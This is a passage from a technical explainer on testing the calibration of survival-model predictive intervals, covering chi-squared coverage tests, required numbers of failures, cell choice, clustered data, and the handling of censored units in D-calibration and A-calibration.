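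This makes the test reject too rarely at the usual 5% level. The conventional cutoff for 8 degrees of freedom is 15.5, and a correct model's statistic exceeds it about 2.6% of the time instead of 5%. About half of all correct models would receive a p-value above 0.9, when only a tenth should, so a value of 0.95 is typical of the overlap and isn't evidence of unusually good calibration. The chi-squared distribution and the statistic's actual distribution agree at a p-value of about 0.01, and beyond that point the chi-squared p-value is too small. The nested counts for the sensors give a statistic of 31.5, which has a p-value of 0.0001 under the chi-squared distribution with 8 degrees of freedom but about 0.001 under the actual distribution.

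An analyst who keeps the nested statistic can find its distribution by simulation. This means drawing 200 uniform numbers in place of the survival values, calculating the nine counts and the statistic, and repeating the process several thousand times. The 5% cutoff is about 12.5. Alternatively, the analyst can correct for the overlap by weighting the nine gaps with the inverse of their covariance matrix. This gives exactly the ten-cell statistic, because the nine nested counts and the ten cell counts determine each other.

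### Counts, percentages and fractions

The units in which the coverage enters the formula matter more than the overlap. If the analyst enters percentages, such as 79 observed against 90 expected, the statistic is 100/n times its value with counts, as though every sample contained 100 failures. If the analyst enters fractions, such as 0.79 against 0.90, it is 1/n times its value with counts, as though the sample contained a single failure.

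Software can introduce a further error, because many chi-squared routines, including R's chisq.test, calculate the expected counts by dividing the observed total among the cells in proportion to their probabilities. This is harmless for proper cells, but for nested counts it replaces the expected total of 900 with the observed 736, which removes most of the shortfall that the test should detect.

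The same 200 sensors therefore give very different answers.

| What enters the formula | Statistic | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate cells, counts | 29.7 | 9 | 0.0005 |
| Ten separate cells, percentages | 14.85 | 9 | 0.095 |
| Nine nested levels, counts | 31.5 | 8 | 0.0001 |
| Nine nested levels, percentages | 15.75 | 8 | 0.046 |
| Nine nested levels, fractions | 0.16 | 8 | almost 1 |
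| Nine nested levels, counts, expected total rescaled to 736 | 1.97 | 8 | 0.98 |

When computed from percentages, the nested version applies a fixed tolerance. If coverage falls short by the same proportion at every level, the statistic exceeds 15.5 only when the shortfall is more than about 19%, which means the 90% intervals contain fewer than about 73% of failures. This limit is the same for 50 failures and 50,000. In a very large sample, intervals that contained 80% of failures instead of 90% would pass easily, despite overwhelming evidence against them. In a small sample, using percentages exaggerates chance variation. With only 20 failures, the statistic is five times its value with counts, and the test would reject a correct model about half the time.

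The nested version cannot reject any model at the 5% level when it is computed from fractions with 8 degrees of freedom. If no interval contained any failures, the statistic would be 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.9 = 4.5, with a p-value of 0.81. The largest possible value, reached when every interval contains every failure, is 14.8, with a p-value of 0.063.

Rescaling the expected total can also hide miscalibration. If the intervals at every level contained half as many failures as they should, with 45% inside the 90% intervals and 5% inside the 10% intervals, the rescaled expected counts would match the observed ones exactly, giving a statistic of 0 and a p-value of 1.

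### Which version produced the published p-values?

The descriptions of coverage calibration do not establish whether the test used counts or whether the analysts separated the nested levels into cells. *Efficient Training of Probabilistic Neural Networks for Survival Analysis* describes, in its appendix, a Pearson test of "expected and observed coverage rates". The word "rates" suggests fractions or percentages, but the appendix does not specify which, and it gives no degrees of freedom. Qi and colleagues released their code as *BNN-ISD*, and its README file explains how to install the software, obtain the data and train a model, but not how to calculate the coverage test. Answering either question would require the evaluation code.

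The published p-values are compatible with good, mediocre or very poor intervals, depending on whether the test used counts, percentages or fractions. The paper reports C-calibration p-values between 0.76 and 0.85 for four neural networks on a set of breast cancer patients. If the test had 8 degrees of freedom, the statistics were between about 4.1 and 5.0. With counts, such values would be typical of a correct model tested on overlapping levels. With percentages, coverage a tenth below nominal at every level would produce them, with 81% of failures inside the 90% intervals, for example. With fractions, coverage would have to be about as poor as if the intervals had contained no failures.

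The degrees of freedom can be worked out when a chi-squared statistic is reported with its p-value. For example, Haider and colleagues report a statistic of 5.99 and a p-value of 0.741 for a Hosmer–Lemeshow test on brain tumour patients. Their formula for ten groups has 8 degrees of freedom, which would give a p-value of 0.65. The reported p-value corresponds to 9 degrees of freedom, probably because some patients were censored and they used a variant of the test for such data. For coverage calibration, the breast cancer results include only the p-value and a "Yes" or "No", so the degrees of freedom can't be worked out this way.

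Analysts can avoid the ambiguity by publishing the number of observed failures and the nine observed coverages. A reader can then multiply each coverage by the number of failures, subtract neighbouring counts and run the ten-cell test. For the sensors, coverages of 7%, 15%, 23%, 31%, 39.5%, 48.5%, 57.5%, 67.5% and 79% from 200 failures give all ten cell counts and the statistic of 29.7.

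## How many observed failures does the check need?

The number of observed failures limits what any of these tests can show. Suppose a workshop runs five new bearings until they break, and all five failure times are inside their 90% intervals. Observed coverage is 100%, but intervals with a true coverage of 70% would also contain all five 17% of the time (0.7⁵ = 0.168).

If failures are independent and each has the same chance of falling inside its interval, the number that do follows a binomial distribution. An exact 95% confidence interval for the true coverage excludes a coverage only if it gives a probability below 2.5% to a count at least as high as the observed one, or to a count at least as low. When five out of five failures fall inside their intervals, no coverage is too high, and the lower limit c solves c⁵ = 0.025. The confidence interval therefore runs from 48% to 100%.

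| Failures inside 90% intervals | Observed coverage | Exact 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 21 of 23 | 91% | 72% to 99% |
| 158 of 200 | 79% | 73% to 84% |
| 1,580 of 2,000 | 79% | 77% to 81% |

Small samples are especially poor at revealing intervals that are too wide. If coverage really is 90%, the probability that all n failure times fall inside their intervals is 0.9ⁿ, which stays above 2.5% until n reaches 36. With fewer than 36 failures, no result can show at the two-sided 5% level that 90% intervals are too wide.

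### Planning the number of failures

The workshop can also work out in advance how many failures it needs to observe. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting 90% intervals whose true coverage is 80%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level.

1. With n failures and true coverage c, observed coverage has a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)/n). This is 0.3/√n if c is 0.9 and 0.4/√n if c is 0.8.
2. The test rejects 90% coverage when observed coverage is more than 1.96 standard deviations below 0.9, so the cutoff is 0.9 − 0.588/√n.
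3. For 80% power, observed coverage must fall below the cutoff 80% of the time when c is 0.8. The cutoff must therefore be 0.84 standard deviations above 0.8, at 0.8 + 0.337/√n.
4. Setting the two expressions equal gives 0.1 = 0.925/√n. So √n is 9.25 and n is 85.5, or 86 failures.

This calculation approximates the binomial distribution as normal. The exact test with 86 failures rejects when there are 15 or more misses and has 76% power. The normal approximation gives the following for other errors.

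| True coverage of the "90%" intervals | Failures needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 70% | 24 |
| 80% | 86 |
| 85% | 316 |
| 88% | 1,856 |
| 95% | 239 |

Halving the gap in coverage roughly quadruples the number of failures needed to detect it. The number also depends on the credible level. The log failure times of the factory's 200 sensors seemed to have a standard deviation 1.3 times what the model assumed. Detecting that error takes about 77 failures at the 90% level, where coverage drops to 79%, but about 180 at the 50% level, where it drops to 40%. These figures count observed failures, and units still running contribute less to the check.

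### The rule of five

The chi-squared test's p-value relies on an approximation that becomes inaccurate when expected counts are small. The usual rule is at least five expected failures per cell, so ten equally probable cells need at least 50 failures.

Statisticians already used five as the customary minimum expected count in the 1930s. Cochran (1952) reviewed the research on minimum expected counts in *The χ² Test of Goodness of Fit*. His later working rule is looser than the textbook version, allowing expected counts as low as 1 if only about one cell in five is below 5. He considered the chi-squared approximation good enough if the true p-value was between 0.04 and 0.06 when the tabulated one was 0.05.

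Kroonenberg and Verbeek (2018) say in *The Tale of Cochran's Rule* that Cochran gave no basis for the rule. They checked it by calculating exact probabilities for 1.3 million contingency tables (counts of units classified in two ways at once) that satisfied it. The rule held up well for most table sizes. For tables with two rows and three columns, the exact probabilities often fell outside Cochran's limits, but only 73 of about a million fell outside a wider range of 0.03 to 0.07. The tables were used to test whether two classifications were independent, so the result is only indirect evidence about coverage cells.

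Cochran's concession doesn't help with ten equal cells, because their expected counts either all reach five or all fall short. But with equal cells, the chi-squared approximation is still fairly good at small counts. If the model is correct, the statistic's mean does not depend on the sample size, and its variance for k equal cells and n failures is 2(k − 1)(1 − 1/n). With 20 failures in ten cells, the variance is 17.1, close to the chi-squared distribution's 18.

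The remaining problem is that the statistic can take only certain values. With 20 failures in ten equal cells, for example, it is always a whole number. A classroom exercise in *I hear, I forget. I do, I understand* (2013) simulates the test with eight equal cells. With 16 observations, or 2 expected per cell, the statistic's distribution had visible jumps. With 64 observations, it was close to the chi-squared curve.

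With five failures in ten cells, the chi-squared statistic has only seven possible values. It exceeds the 5% cutoff of 16.9 exactly when three or more failures land in the same cell. This happens 8.6% of the time if the model is correct, so the test would raise false alarms at nearly twice its stated rate.

Fifty failures are enough to make the p-value roughly trustworthy, but not to make the test powerful. With only 50 failures, the ten-cell coverage test would have rejected the sensors' model a little under 40% of the time. An exact binomial test of the 90% level alone would have rejected it about 60% of the time.

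### How many cells to use

More cells show where a model goes wrong, but each one adds chance variation. Rolke and Gutierrez Gongora (2020), in *A Chi-square Goodness-of-Fit Test for Continuous Distributions against a known Alternative*, simulated a test of uniformity on slightly tilted data, equivalent to 55% of units failing before their predicted median instead of 50%. They tried 2 to 21 cells on samples of 100 to 2,000, and two cells gave the highest power at every sample size.

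The chi-squared test has less power against a smooth tilt with ten cells than with two, because the extra cells capture little more of the tilt but raise the 5% cutoff from 3.8 to 16.9. Each failure adds 0.0100 to the average statistic with two cells and 0.0132 with ten. With 500 failures, the power is about 61% with two cells and 37% with ten.

However, two cells split at the predicted median would be useless for the sensors, because the surpluses of early and late failures would cancel out. Rolke and Gutierrez Gongora simulated departures from uniformity with this kind of symmetry, and their procedure selected six equal cells. Its average power was 38%, compared with 22% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

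Their procedure searches for the cells that would best reveal one specified error. The search does not use the observed data, so it does not inflate the false-alarm rate. Across 140 simulated cases its average power was 55%, compared with 34% for a histogram-style division that started from 50 cells. An analyst who cannot name a likely error in advance cannot use this procedure, and ten cells are then a reasonable compromise.

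When expected counts are too small, analysts usually merge neighbouring cells. *Simulation Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data* (2024) does this until every cell has an expected count of at least five. With 20 failures, an analyst would have to replace the ten coverage cells with four, for example with boundaries at the 25%, 50% and 75% levels. The merging should depend only on expected counts. An analyst who looks at the observed counts first could merge a cell that has too many failures with a neighbour that has too few, which would hide the misfit.

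### Exact and simulated p-values

For five failures in ten cells, a computer can list every possible arrangement and calculate the exact distribution of X² instead of using the chi-squared approximation. If three failures share a cell and the other two are in separate cells, X² is 17. The chi-squared p-value is 0.049, low enough to reject the model at the 5% level, but the exact p-value is 0.086.

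For larger samples, simulating uniform survival values is easier, as with the nested coverage counts. With 9,999 simulated samples, the p-value is (1 + the number of simulated statistics at least as large as the observed one) / 10,000.

*Remember the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016) recommends setting the cutoff by simulation even where a formula exists, because the formula can be very approximate. For tests of independence, the equivalent is to shuffle one of the two classifications repeatedly and recalculate the statistic each time. *USP* (2021) describes this fix as "well-known, though surprisingly rarely applied".

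Another option is to test several proportions separately with exact binomial tests. *T-Cal* (2022) describes this for models that predict only a few distinct probabilities. It uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate among the tests. With nine coverage levels, a test would need a p-value of about 0.0056 or less to reject calibration. This threshold is stricter than necessary because coverage errors in nested intervals tend to occur together.

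Exact methods control the false-alarm rate, but they have little power when there are few failures. With five failures, an exact binomial test rejects 90% coverage only if three or more failure times fall outside their intervals. If true coverage were 70%, the test would reject 16% of the time.

### Many rows from one machine

These calculations all count independent outcomes, and a data set often has far fewer of those than rows. In *RULSurv*, Lillelund and colleagues used vibration recordings from bearings that ran until they broke, with five bearings under each of three loads. They cut the recordings into short windows and treated each window as a row with its own time to failure. This gave 635 rows at the highest load, 1,586 at the middle one and 4,930 at the lowest, but each set came from only five bearings and five failures.

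If a bearing lasts much longer than the model predicts, the prediction is probably too short in most of its rows. Let ρ be the correlation between two rows of the same machine in whether the failure falls inside the interval, and let m be the number of rows per machine. The variance of observed coverage is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent rows. So n rows are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

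independent outcomes. If the 635 rows were divided equally among the five bearings, m would be 127, and a correlation of 0.5 would make them worth about 10 independent outcomes. The 4,930 rows would also be worth about 10. However finely the recordings are cut, the value cannot exceed the number of machines divided by ρ.

A binomial test that treated the 635 rows as independent would reject 90% coverage whenever observed coverage was outside about 88% to 92%. With only 10 independent outcomes, a correct model's observed coverage would fall outside that range most of the time. Simulated p-values don't help if the simulation also draws 635 independent numbers. The simplest remedy is to use one row per machine, at an inspection time chosen in advance. Another is to keep all the rows and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole machines.

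### Counting passed folds

Cross-validation makes better use of a small data set. The analyst splits the data into, say, five parts (folds) and fits the model five times, each time testing it on the fold left out. Some studies, including *RULSurv*, run a calibration test on each fold and report how many passed with a p-value above 0.05.

This tally has no known error rate. If the five tests were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, a correct model would pass all five 77% of the time. But the tests are related, because any two of the five fitted models share three quarters of their training data. If the tests always agreed, a correct model would pass all five 95% of the time. The true figure depends on how strongly the tests are related, which can't be determined from the tally. There is also no agreed number of passes below which the model is rejected.

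A model can also pass many tests because the tests are weak. If five independent tests each had only a 20% chance of detecting an error, a wrong model would pass all five about a third of the time.

Pooling the held-out outcomes keeps evidence that is lost when each fold is tested separately. Suppose the 200 sensors, 42 of which failed outside their 90% intervals, were divided into five folds of 40 with 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9 misses. An exact binomial test would reject 90% coverage in the folds with 9 misses but not in those with 8, so three of the five folds would pass. Yet if coverage is 90%, the probability of 42 or more misses in 200 is only about 3 in a million. The pooled outcomes may still be somewhat dependent because the folds share training data.

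### When there are too many failures to pass

With a very large sample, a test will detect errors too small to matter, because no model is exactly right.

da Silva and Alvares (2026), in *The C-index illusion*, tested a published model of hard-drive failure using records from the storage company Backblaze. It is a Cox model, a standard non-Bayesian regression for failure times. It ranked the drives very well, with a concordance of 0.96, but D-calibration rejected it with a p-value of 2.6 × 10⁻¹³⁶. On average, the share of drives in each of the ten cells differed from the expected 10% by only 1.78 percentage points, and the largest difference was 2.79 points.

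The p-value is tiny because the sample is large. The model was fitted to 17,826 drives, roughly 5,000 of which had failed. With 9 degrees of freedom, a p-value of 2.6 × 10⁻¹³⁶ corresponds to an X² of about 660. For this many drives, that implies a typical gap of 1.9 percentage points per cell, which agrees with the reported average. With the same gaps and only 100 drives, X² would average about 13, giving a p-value of around 0.2. With 1,000 drives, it would average about 46, and the p-value would be below one in a million.

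The p-value therefore cannot rank models tested on different samples. A loan-default model in the same study, tested on 6,457 loans, had a larger average cell error (1.92 points) and a much larger maximum (6.50 points), but its p-value was less extreme, at 7 × 10⁻¹⁰⁸.

For the drives, da Silva and Alvares also compared predicted and observed risk at three fixed times. The last column gives the absolute gap between the two, averaged over groups of drives with similar predictions.

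| Months in service | Predicted share failed | Observed share failed | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.1% | 4.3% | 1.8 points |
| 24 | 8.3% | 9.6% | 2.1 points |
| 36 | 12.4% | 14.6% | 2.5 points |

An error of about 2 points matters more for some uses of the predictions than for others. It would hardly affect a judgment about whether a particular drive is likely to last three years. But observed first-year failures were 37% above the prediction, so a company that used the prediction to order first-year spares for 10,000 such drives would buy 313 and need 430.

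These numbers describe how well the model fits the drives it was fitted to. When da Silva and Alvares tried to refit it on part of the data and test it on the rest, the fitting procedure did not converge. The sample combines healthy drives more than seven years old with failed drives of any age, so its failure rates would not apply to an ordinary fleet. The D-calibration result also assumes that drives left the study for reasons unrelated to their risk of failure.

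An effect size, such as the gap between nominal and observed coverage, has to accompany the p-value because a large error in a small sample and a tiny error in a large one can give the same p-value. *X-CAL* (2021) criticizes calibration tests for giving only a rigid yes-or-no answer. Ebrahim's master's thesis (2026) compares about 30 tests for logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, and recommends using calibration plots alongside them.

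For coverage, the natural effect size is the observed coverage at each level with its confidence interval. The analyst can set tolerable limits beforehand, for example that 90% credible intervals should contain between 85% and 95% of failures, and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within them. If true coverage is 90%, the confidence interval extends about 5 percentage points either way with 139 failures and about 2 with 865. The workshop with five bearings could not reach either precision, even with a perfect model.

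## What happens when some units have not failed yet?

The tests so far need a failure time for every unit. For a unit censored at time c, the analyst knows only that the survival value u is below S(c). Dropping censored units and testing the rest makes even a correct model look wrong.

### Why dropping the survivors distorts the check

Because the censored units tend to be the long-lived ones, the failures that remain in the data are disproportionately early. Fernández and Gretton (2018), in *A maximum-mean-discrepancy goodness-of-fit test for censored data*, give the formula. Let F(x) be the probability of failing by time x and G(x) the probability that observation has ended by then, with the two independent. The share of all units that the analyst sees fail by time x is then not F(x) but

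∫₀ˣ (1 − G(t)) dF(t).

Each failure counts only in proportion to the chance that the unit was still under observation when it happened.

Suppose a model is exactly right and units leave the study at random, at a rate that is always r times their failure rate. A share r/(1 + r) of the units is censored, and the survival values of the observed failures have density (r + 1)uʳ instead of being uniform. The table shows the results an analyst would get after dropping the censored units.

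| Units censored | Observed failures before the predicted median | Inside 50% intervals | Inside 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 58% | 52% | 91% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 97% | 24% | 77% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 6% | 60% |

The row for 50% censoring is misleading because coverage is perfect at every level even though three quarters of the observed failures come before the predicted median. At the 90% level, 9.75% of the observed failures come before their intervals and 0.25% come after, so the excess of early failures happens to offset the shortage of late ones. An analyst who checked only coverage would see nothing wrong, but D-calibration on the same failures would reject the correct model.

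### Intervals that outlast the test

Some intervals extend past the end of observation. The factory's 90% predictive interval for a sensor runs from 5 to 349 hours. If the factory stops its test at 200 hours, a correct model implies that about 5% of the sensors will have failed before 5 hours, 79% will have failed between 5 and 200 hours, and 16% will still be running. Depending on when those last sensors fail, the interval's true coverage could be anywhere from 79% to 95%. Only intervals up to about the 68% level end before 200 hours and can be checked completely.

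Simulations show how much censoring degrades the upper limit, because every simulated failure time is known. Carvisiglia, Ranciati and Signorelli (2026), in *Dynamic prediction intervals for survival times*, fitted a Cox-type model to censored training data, read 90% intervals off its survival curves, and compared them with the true failure times of new subjects. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. The table gives their results for 1,000 training subjects, a mild violation of the model's assumptions, and predictions made at time 2 for subjects who had not yet had the event.

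| Intended censoring | Lower limit alone | Upper limit alone | Two-sided interval | Two-sided, cut off at the last observed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91% | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| 35% | 91% | 79% | 91% | 88% |
| 50% | 91% | 52% | 93% | 82% |

All the entries should be 90%, except that cutting off an interval can lower its coverage. The lower limit is reliable because it is based on many early failures, but the upper limit depends on the part of the curve where there is little or no data. The paper explains the good two-sided coverage by saying that the stable lower limit compensates for the poor upper one. That cannot be the whole reason, since a two-sided interval can't cover more failures than fall below its own upper limit. A likelier explanation is that the two-sided interval uses a later upper limit, which is infinite whenever the fitted curve never falls far enough. No failure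 time can exceed an infinite limit, so it raises coverage without making a prediction.

Carvisiglia and colleagues also tried a correction that reads the limits off the curve at quantiles of the survival values of observed failures, instead of at the usual survival probabilities. They weighted each failure by one over the estimated chance of still being under observation at that time, so a failure when only 40% of subjects would still be followed counts as 2.5 failures. At 50% censoring, this raised the upper limit's coverage from 52% to 62%. Weighting cannot make up for missing failures later than the last one observed.

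They could not measure coverage on real patients, because only 404 of the 1,643 participants in a study of Alzheimer's disease received a dementia diagnosis. The 90% upper limits from the uncorrected model covered 96% to 98% of the diagnoses made after the prediction, and those from the corrected model covered 92% to 95%, but between 75% and 89% of the limits from both methods were infinite. They warn that such figures describe only the observed events. These events are mostly early, when an upper limit is easy to satisfy. If random removals censored three quarters of the subjects, a correct 90% upper limit would cover more than 99.9% of the observed events, so a result near 90% does not prove that the limit is right.

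### Spreading a censored unit over its possible outcomes

Haider and colleagues keep the censored units in D-calibration by dividing each one among the cells where its failure might still fall.

1. Calculate v = S(c), the predicted survival probability at the time c when observation ended.
2. The unit's unknown u must be below v. If the model is right and removal is unrelated to failure, every value between 0 and v is equally likely.
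3. Give each cell that lies entirely below v a share equal to its width divided by v.
4. Give the cell that contains v the share (v − lower edge)/v, and give the cells above it nothing.
5. Add these fractions to the counts of observed failures and calculate X² with the usual expected count of n/10 in every cell.

A unit censored at v = 0.25 adds 0.2 to the cell from 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.4 to each of the two cells below it. Each share is the model's probability that the unit fails in that cell, given that it survived until the censoring time c, so the shares always add up to 1. If the model is correct, the cells therefore still receive equal counts on average. Haider and colleagues prove this for strictly decreasing survival curves.

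The rule works for central intervals too. An interval with lower and upper u-limits a and b contains the failure if u lies between them. For a censored unit, the possible values of u run from 0 to v, and the part of that range inside the interval runs from a to the smaller of b and v. The unit therefore counts as covered by

max(0, min(b, v) − a) / v.

At the 80% level, a is 0.1 and b is 0.9. A unit censored at v = 0.5 counts as (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8 of a covered failure.

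| S(c) when observation ended | Share counted as covered at the 80% level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 or less | 0 |

A unit removed at the very start receives exactly the nominal coverage. A unit removed just after its interval began receives more, because it can no longer fail before the interval. A unit that has outlived its interval is certainly a miss, even though its failure was never observed. The bearing that the mechanic replaced after 60 million revolutions had v = 0.58, so it counts as 0.57 of a covered failure at the 50% level.

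For the ten-cell chi-squared test, the analyst adds these fractions to the covered counts first.

### The missing outcomes come from the hypothesis under test

Spreading each censored unit across the cells keeps the counts right on average but makes them vary too little. An observed failure lands in a single cell by chance, and the chi-squared distribution allows for that variation. A unit removed at time zero instead adds exactly 0.1 to each of the ten cells, which matches the model's prediction whether or not the model is right.

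The effect is easy to calculate when half of the n units are removed at time zero.

1. The removed units contribute n/20 to every cell, which is half the expected count of n/10.
2. The gap between observed and expected counts therefore comes entirely from the other half of the units.
3. The gap is the same as if only those n/2 units had been tested, but the formula divides its square by n/10 instead of n/20.
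4. X² is therefore half of what it would have been without the removed units.

The statistic for the observed half would have to reach 33.8 to exceed the 5% cutoff of 16.9. With 9 degrees of freedom, a correct model produces a value that large about once in 10,000 tests, so the actual false-alarm rate is about 0.01% instead of 5%.

Filling in missing outcomes also makes a wrong model look better calibrated. The factory's 200 sensors gave a coverage statistic of 29.7 and a p-value of 0.0005. If the data file also listed 200 sensors that left the study on the first day, the statistic would fall to 14.85 and the p-value would rise to 0.095. The reported coverage of the 90% intervals would rise from 79% to 84.5% without any new evidence about the sensors. Effect sizes calculated from filled-in outcomes are therefore also biased towards the nominal level.

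Later removals have a similar but weaker effect. When units leave at random at a constant multiple of their failure rate, a correct model's D-calibration statistic averages 7.5 at 20% censoring and 4.9 at 50%, instead of 9.

Haider and colleagues recognised part of the problem. They note that almost any model would look calibrated on a data set with many patients censored at time zero, and that filling in outcomes raises p-values for correct models. This helps explain why the Kaplan–Meier curve had a p-value of 1.000 on all eight of their data sets.

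A test can use the same rule without assuming a chi-squared distribution. Fernández and Gretton spread each censored unit evenly over its remaining range and measure the distance between the result and a uniform distribution. They set the cutoff with a bootstrap that multiplies the units' contributions by random weights. Units removed at time zero do not distort the test, because they add nothing to the distance or its variation. If a unit is known only to have failed between two inspections, the method spreads it over that range.

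The leniency shows up in large comparisons. Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, ran ten prediction methods on 49 data sets and recorded how often D-calibration rejected the fitted models. They reported rejection rates for a regularised Cox regression (CoxNet) and two neural networks.

| Share of units censored | CoxNet | DeepSurv | DeepHit |
|---|---|---|---|
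| At most 40% | 24.6% | 27.7% | 33.8% |
| At least 80% | 0% | 0% | 13.3% |

Dening and colleagues attribute the drop to the spreading of censored units. The models probably weren't really better on the heavily censored data, but the comparison does not isolate the cause. Only nine of the data sets had at least 80% censoring, and heavy censoring also leaves fewer failures, which would weaken any test. Lack of data can't be the only reason, though, since one of the nine covers 52,422 hard drives, about 2,600 of which failed. Scores from X-CAL, a continuous version of D-calibration, also improved with censoring. Dening and colleagues still consider X-CAL useful for comparing models on the same data set, but not for judging one model's calibration on heavily censored data.

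### A-calibration

An analyst can lower the expected counts instead of completing the observed ones. Simonsen and Waagepetersen (2025) do this in *A-calibration* with Akritas's 1988 test for censored data.

The test uses w = 1 − S(t), the predicted probability that a unit has failed by time t, where t is when the unit failed or left. This probability rises from 0 as the unit ages.

1. Calculate w for every unit.
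2. Divide the range of w into K cells. For each cell k, let N_k be the number of observed failures in it. Censored units do not count.
3. Calculate the expected number of observed failures, E_k = n ∫ (1 − Ĥ(w))/(1 − w) dw, with the integral taken over cell k. Ĥ(w) is the share of all units, failed or censored, whose own value is at most w.
4. Calculate Σ (N_k − E_k)²/E_k and compare it with the chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom.

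The formula in step 3 accounts for the bias that dropping censored units causes. The expected number of observed failures in a cell is n∫(1 − G)dF, which depends on the unknown censoring distribution G. When failure and censoring are independent, the chance that a unit is still under observation is (1 − G)(1 − F) = 1 − H. Akritas therefore replaced 1 − G with (1 − Ĥ)/(1 − F₀), where F₀ is the failure distribution under the hypothesis. On the w scale, F₀(w) = w.

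Here n(1 − Ĥ(w)) is the number of units still running, and dw/(1 − w) is the predicted chance that each of them fails in the next small step. A unit that leaves at w adds ln((1 − l)/(1 − min(w, m))) to the expected count of each cell it enters, where l and m are the cell's lower and upper edges. A unit removed at time zero adds nothing.

This also explains why the test has K degrees of freedom and not K − 1. Pearson's test loses one degree of freedom because its observed and expected totals must be equal. Here the expected total depends on how long the units ran and need not match the number of failures. If the model is right, running units fail at the predicted rate whatever happened earlier, so the gap between observed and expected failures in one cell does not determine the gap in the next. Each gap has a variance of about E_k.

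To compare the two methods, suppose the factory had stopped its test of 200 sensors at the predicted median life. It would have seen 99 failures, with 101 sensors still running. The expected counts below assume failures were spread evenly within each cell.

| Range of u | Running at the start | Observed failures | Expected by A-calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 200 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 168 | 19 | 18.6 |
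| 0.7 to 0.8 | 149 | 17 | 18.7 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 132 | 16 | 19.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 116 | 15 | 19.7 |

A-calibration with these five cells gives a statistic of 10.1 and a p-value of 0.07. D-calibration spreads the 101 running sensors over the five later cells at 20.2 each, almost exactly the expected 20. It gives a statistic of 9.8 with 9 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.37. Both calculations include the same surplus of early failures, but D-calibration's p-value is higher because it adds five cells that nearly match the expected counts even though no failures were observed in them.

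### How the two tests compare

Simonsen and Waagepetersen simulated failure times from a known model with four predictors and censored between 0% and 50% of them at a constant rate, at a uniformly distributed time, or at time zero. They then tested the true model and distorted versions of it, using samples of 100 and 1,000 units, ten cells and 20,000 repetitions.

At a nominal 5% level, A-calibration's rejection rate for the true model approached 5% as the samples grew. D-calibration's rejection rate settled at a lower value that depended on the censoring. With 1,000 units and 20% censored at a constant rate, D-calibration rejected the true model 1.7% of the time according to the paper's text, but 1.3% according to one figure caption. The average statistic of 7.5 calculated above implies about 1.7%, which agrees with the text.

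D-calibration had a lower false-alarm rate than A-calibration, but in most settings it also had less power to detect wrong models. A-calibration kept its advantage when the researchers lowered its significance level to match D-calibration's actual false-alarm rate. When the model's shape parameter was 20% too low, A-calibration rejected the model almost every time with 1,000 units, even at 50% censoring. According to the abstract, A-calibration did as well or better in every case, but the results section includes small exceptions. D-calibration was slightly ahead with 100 units and light censoring, or with no censoring and a wrong scale parameter.

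The same paper compares the tests on 2,982 breast cancer patients from Rotterdam, 57% of whom were censored. In each of 5,000 random splits, the researchers fitted three models to 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. The calibration slope in the table is a separate check at five years, and its ideal value is 1.

| Model | Concordance | Calibration slope | Average p-value, A-calibration | Average p-value, D-calibration |
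|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull regression, age only | 0.578 | 0.592 | 0.019 | 0.341 |
| Weibull regression, all predictors | 0.662 | 1.106 | 0.114 | 0.498 |
| Random survival forest, all predictors | 0.672 | 1.086 | 0.336 | 0.702 |

At the 5% level, A-calibration rejects the age-only model and D-calibration rejects none of the three. The other measures support the rejection, since a slope of 0.592 means the age-only predictions were far too spread out. In one split the paper examines separately, D-calibration gave the age-only model a higher p-value than it gave the full regression. The averages of the p-values are not themselves p-values. A correct model's p-values would average around 0.5 over independent samples, so an average of 0.114 is weaker support for the full regression than it looks.

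If follow-up ends at a fixed time, w never reaches 1, so A-calibration stops the cells at the largest value in the data. The A-calibration paper acknowledges that Akritas's theory does not cover this adjustment, though it worked in the paper's simulations, and that the choice of cells is still arbitrary. Because no model is exactly true, the paper suggests testing at a 1% level, or treating a higher p-value as a sign of better calibration when models share the same test data and cells. The second suggestion has the weakness of any ranking by p-values.

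Akritas's test can also reject correct models too often when the sample is small. Fernández and Gretton found a slight excess of rejections with 30 or 50 observations, even though they used only four cells. Using more cells would require more data.

### Counting failures between removals

Akritas's test still relies on a normal approximation for the counts. Lee (2026), in *Assessing survival models by interval testing with Poisson-binomial distributions*, avoids this approximation by using the fact that units leave only by failing between one removal and the next. The number of failures in such a stretch follows a binomial distribution, whose parameters are the number of units running at its start and the model's probability that a running unit fails before the stretch ends. Adding up the failures in neighbouring stretches gives the distribution for any longer period, such as a tenth of the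 follow-up time.

Every period gets its own p-value, which shows where a model goes wrong. In a melanoma trial with 187 patients on the drug dabrafenib, for example, a constant-rate model predicted 4.8 deaths in the first month, but one occurred. Lee also combines the p-values into an overall test.

The choice of periods can greatly change the test's result. Lee fitted seven standard models to data from a second melanoma trial. With periods that ran from one censoring time to the next, the combined test rejected none of them, and the smallest p-value was 0.85. With ten periods of equal length, it rejected six of the seven at the 5% level. The periods between censoring times were short, and most had no deaths and an expected count near zero, so they added almost no information.

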